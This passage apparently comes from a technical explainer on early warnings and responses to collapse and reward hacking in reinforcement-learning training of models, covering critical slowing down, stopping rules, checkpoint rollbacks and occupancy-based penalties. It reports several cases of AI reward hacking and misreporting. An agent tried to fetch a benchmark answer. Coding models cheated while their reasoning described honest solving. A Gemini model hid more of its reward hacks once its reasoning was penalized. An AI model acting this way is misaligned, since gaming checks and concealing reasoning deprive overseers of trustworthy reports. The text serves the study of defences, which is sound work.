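High entropy can also be a warning sign. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that performance suffered when entropy fell too low or rose too high, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* warns that preventing one problem can cause the other. In some runs, entropy fell early and then climbed steadily. A single lower limit would miss that climb, so an entropy alarm needs to respond to sharp movement in either direction and be used with a separate measure of whether the model still succeeds.

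### Do fluctuations grow before a tipping point?

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings that don't depend on the details of a system. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. The effects of these disturbances accumulate, so the system's fluctuations become larger and successive measurements become more alike.

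Let $y_n$ be the system's distance from its resting state at step $n$. In the simplest model,

$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + \sigma\varepsilon_n \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is random noise with a variance of 1, $\sigma$ is its strength and $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. When $a$ is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step. When $a$ is 0.95, halving takes about 14 steps and the variance is nearly eight times as large.

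Hwang and Hwang's model of answers with two stable states shows when this should work. With ten possible answers, the even split becomes unstable when exploration strength $c$ falls below 0.10. Under natural policy gradient, a small deviation from the even split shrinks at a rate of $c - 0.10$. If the noise stays constant, slowly lowering $c$ has these effects:

| Exploration strength $c$ | Time for a small deviation to halve | Variance compared with $c = 0.30$ |
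|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 6.9 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.11 | 69 | 20 |

The answers' average shares don't change as $c$ falls toward the jump, but the fluctuations around those averages grow twentyfold. A developer who tracked the fluctuations would have a warning well before the jump, provided $c$ fell slowly enough for the fluctuations to build up.

If $c$ stays at 0.15, the even split is stable, but if chance raises one answer's share from 10% to just over 16%, that answer takes over. Recovery is no slower shortly before such a jump than it was hundreds of steps earlier, so recovery time gives no warning.

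Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, simulated both situations in another two-state system. Variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements) rose before the jump when they slowly moved the system toward its threshold, but not when they held the conditions fixed and let noise cause the jump. They also found no significant rise in either measure before any of the abrupt climate shifts they examined in Greenland ice records, which suggests that noise caused the shifts.

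Ditlevsen and Johnsen argue that variance and autocorrelation must both rise to count as a warning of a tipping point, because stronger noise alone increases variance. In model training, a higher learning rate or smaller batches could raise the variance without bringing the model closer to a tipping point.

*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) points out that any large random excursion has a characteristic build-up, whether or not the system was at unusual risk. Researchers who study only runs that collapsed will therefore tend to find what looks like a warning in the steps just before the jump. A fair test also needs runs that didn't collapse.

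Even a real signal may be hard to measure. At $c = 0.11$, a deviation takes about 100 time units to shrink by two thirds, so a record of 100 units contains only about one independent fluctuation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with many variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold. This may apply to language models, which have billions of parameters, though their behavior may depend on far fewer combinations of them.

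Some failures have no tipping point. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behavior from the start, its share of the model's outputs grows from the start, however small it is. Slower recovery can't give warning in that case, because the model doesn't recover at any stage.

### Does entropy collapse come without warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, claim that critical slowing down doesn't apply to systems that reinforce their own most common outputs. In their model, $P_t(s)$ is the probability of output $s$ out of $N$ possible outputs, and each update changes it to

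$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\frac{P_t(s)^\alpha}{\sum_{k} P_t(k)^\alpha} + \frac{\beta}{N}$$

The strength of the reinforcement is $\alpha$, and the share of fresh, evenly spread outputs is $\beta$. The even distribution becomes unstable when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(1-\beta)$. With 50 outputs and $\beta = 0.003$, that threshold is 1.003, and just beyond it one output's share jumps from 2% to about 82%. Truong and Truong argue that because the jump is discontinuous, variance and recovery time stay finite up to the threshold and give no warning.

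Their own calculation contradicts this. They show that each update multiplies a small deviation from the even distribution by $(1-\beta)\alpha$, which reaches 1 at the threshold. This factor is the $a$ in the simple model of fluctuations. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a deviation halves in about 6 steps. At $\alpha = 1$, halving takes about 230 steps, and with constant noise the variance is more than 30 times as large as at $\alpha = 0.9$. The halving time and the variance both grow without limit as $\alpha$ approaches the threshold at 1.003.

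Slowing down can also precede a discontinuous jump. Scheffer and colleagues' main example is a harvested population that crashes discontinuously. *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) also predicts longer recovery times before continuous transitions and probably before discontinuous ones.

The practical warning against relying on entropy may still be sound for other reasons. Entropy is at its maximum when all outputs are equally likely, so small deviations barely change it. If one of ten answers rises from 10% to 12%, entropy falls by only about 0.1%. Tracking the shares of individual answers would reveal the growing fluctuations much sooner. Truong and Truong also estimate that when models train repeatedly on their own outputs, typical settings already put them past the threshold. Such a model would start to collapse at once, so there would be no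 gradual approach to the threshold to observe.

Recovery should be easier to test directly in a language model than in a lake or a climate, because developers can copy the model. They could briefly train a copy to favor one answer, return it to normal training and measure how long the answer's share takes to fall back. In the two-state model, the time for half the increase to disappear would grow from 3.5 units at $c = 0.30$ to 69 at $c = 0.11$. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show whether recovery was slowing, without disturbing the original run.

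## What can be done once a warning appears?

After a warning, developers can stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint, limit how far the policy moves, or repair the reward. How much time they have depends on how fast the model is getting worse.

Responding late to a slow decline does little harm. In the hypothetical run based on Gao and colleagues' formula, quality peaks around step 272, and stopping 100 steps later loses only about 6% of the gain. But if 10% of rollouts contain an exploit and its log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, 94% will contain it 50 steps later.

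The response to fast failures may have to be automatic. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff to concerning model activity and trigger a pause if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI built these tools after incidents with rogue agents, so they don't monitor for falling quality, but a training alarm could use the same rule. A 30-minute wait lasts about one training step if each step takes 25 minutes, but 60 steps if each takes 30 seconds, and the exploit in the example would have taken over by then.

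### Stopping at a safe point

The simplest rule is to stop when a separate evaluation declines and keep the best checkpoint. This suits slow declines but requires a trustworthy measure of quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy could be.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, giving less weight to later steps. These numbers form its occupancy measure:

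$$\eta(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the policy's expected reward. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function is a direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, and its corners are policies that never act at random.

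If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both. But once the policy reaches the boundary of the region, it has to turn and slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that developers consider possible between the two rewards. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

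$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. The right side is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that can't affect how policies rank.

Suppose both rewards have length 1 and $\theta$ is 30 degrees, so the threshold is 0.5. Along a side at 50 degrees to the proxy, the proxy reward rises by 0.64 per unit of distance, and training continues. Along the next side, at 70 degrees, it rises by only 0.34, and training stops. The true reward could point anywhere from 40 to 100 degrees away from that side, so stopping could give up a gain in true reward of up to 0.77 per unit or avoid a loss of up to 0.17.

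The rule requires a trustworthy value for $\theta$, which developers could estimate from expert judgments of the true reward. If they set it too low, the rule may give no protection, and if they set it too high, training stops earlier than necessary. They also need the occupancy measures, which they can estimate from rollouts, though the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation. Estimating them would be very hard for a language model, which can write an astronomical number of different texts.

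Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But policies trained with the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, so the rule often gave up reward to prevent a decline that wouldn't have happened. It makes most sense where any decline would be very harmful.

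In principle, the rule suits both slow and sudden failures, because it can compare any two policies and reject even a single large update. But the experiments applied it to policies optimized under steadily increasing pressure, so they don't show how well it works on a noisy training run. At the stopping point, developers could also collect more information about the true reward, which might reduce the angle and let them continue safely.

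### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Stopping also gives up anything the model could still have learned. Developers can instead roll back to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with different settings. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Another language model scored its answers from 0 to 1.

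Their alarm goes off when two conditions hold for several checks in a row:

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \qquad\qquad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are moving averages of entropy and answer score at step $u$, and $w$ is the length of the window. The alarm goes off only if entropy has fallen by at least $\delta_H$ while the score has changed by no more than $\delta_a$, because falling entropy alone can be a healthy sign. Tai and colleagues don't give the window length or the thresholds, so it is hard to judge how early the alarm would go off in another run.

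After entropy collapsed and the score stopped improving, the researchers returned to the checkpoint from step 20. They raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. They also restored the optimizer's state. Optimizers usually keep running averages of past updates, and averages left over from the collapse could keep pushing the restored model toward another one.

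Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than in the original continuation. It scored 42.3% at step 25, with a limit of 75 rounds. In the final benchmark tests, with a limit of 50, it scored 35.7%. Tai and colleagues don't say which limit applied to the original continuation, so a higher limit could explain part of the improvement. They also changed the checkpoint, the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

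The collapse in this run was a loss of exploration, with no evidence of reward hacking. Rolling back a model that has learned an exploit only delays the exploit unless developers also fix the flaw that allows it. If the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, a model rolled back to the point where the exploit appears in 1% of rollouts will return to 50% in about 46 steps. More exploration could even help the model find new exploits. In one rollout from step 16, Tai and colleagues' agent found a public benchmark that seemed to contain its question and tried to retrieve the answer.

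When a collapse shows hysteresis, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works clearly better than easing the pressure on the collapsed model. In Hwang and Hwang's model with ten possible answers, raising exploration strength to 0.15 after a collapse still leaves the leading answer with 84% of the outputs. The same strength keeps the answers spread out if developers first restore a checkpoint in which no answer has more than about 16% of the outputs. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because some of their collapsed language models recovered at lower strengths than the theory predicted.

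To have such a checkpoint, developers need to save often and keep old copies. In the earlier example of a slow build-up at an exploration strength of 0.09, the leading answer's share behaves like this:

| Time units | Leading answer's share | Can a rollback to this point succeed at strength 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | Yes |
| 235 | 16% | Barely |
| 250 | 37% | No |
| 256 | 83% | No |

If a developer saves every 50 units and keeps only the latest copy, the checkpoint from 250 is already too late and has overwritten the one from 200, which was still usable. Developers need to keep more checkpoints when the alarm comes late. If it comes 60 steps after the last recoverable point and they save every 20 steps, the three newest checkpoints are useless and they need a fourth.

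Saving checkpoints often also reduces how much training must be repeated. Generating rollouts took Tai and colleagues about 25 minutes per step after the first five steps, so repeating 5 steps would take about 2 hours and repeating 50 would take about 21 hours. If the decline is slow, checkpoint spacing affects quality less, because checkpoints near the peak are almost equally good. But the decline will probably return if training resumes with the same reward and settings.

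### Limiting the states a policy reaches

A penalty for moving away from a trusted policy acts throughout training, so it doesn't depend on a timely alarm. The usual KL penalty compares actions, which can miss the accumulated effect of many small changes, such as slightly lower insulin doses. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which covers the states that the policy reaches. Scaling the occupancy measure so that its entries add up to 1 gives a distribution $\mu$, and the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

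$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

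Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.7. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.125. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward may have fallen by up to 0.625. Developers need to know $r$ to use this guarantee, which holds only if the new policy visits no states that the base policy never reaches.

The chi-squared divergence is also more sensitive than KL divergence to behavior that was rare under the base policy. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence fell to 0.0006 at the highest error threshold. The chi-squared divergence would have stayed at about 25, so a penalty based on it would still have discouraged the change.

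Occupancy measures are too large to compute directly in realistic tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to calculate the penalty. They tested the method on traffic, pandemic and glucose control, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. The table shows median true reward over five runs.

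| Task | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty helped most in the tomato task, where it did better than training on the true reward. In glucose control, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. Both penalties worked well in the traffic task, but in the pandemic task neither came close to training on the true reward.

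These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Developers who can't measure the true reward might choose a worse strength, although the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. In traffic, a KL penalty on states alone was unreliable. Its median was good, at −1,340, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22,600, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

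In single-turn chat, limiting states and limiting actions are equivalent, because the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues' method then differs from the usual KL penalty only in using the chi-squared divergence. In their chatbot experiment, the chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. That 0.13 gap is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Penalizing states should matter more for agents, whose actions determine what they see next.

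The gains in the table seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty mostly delayed the damage in image models, but the strength of the penalty could explain the difference. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of outputs and earns one point more than the alternative. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the exploit appears in only 0.7% of outputs at the best balance between reward and penalty, however long training lasts. With a weight of 0.1, it eventually reaches 96%, so the penalty only delays it. But the stronger penalty would also hold back a useful skill that starts out equally rare and earns the same reward.

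A penalty can limit a slow decline or give developers more time before an exploit takes over, but it can also make cheating harder to notice. Golechha and colleagues found that coding models still learned to cheat under a KL penalty, while their written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem.

### Repairing the reward or training on the alarm

If a warning identifies a specific flaw in the reward, developers can correct it. This suits both sudden and gradual failure if they first restore a checkpoint from before the damage. For example, if the model can overwrite a test, blocking write access removes that exploit. A training order that delays the onset of degradation, like those Deng and colleagues chose with their simulator, can give developers time to find the flaw, but they must choose it before the run begins.

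Developers can also add a detector's output to the reward, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward, which made images more realistic. But the detector then becomes part of the proxy, so fewer alarms no longer show that the problem is going away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, but the share of reward hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
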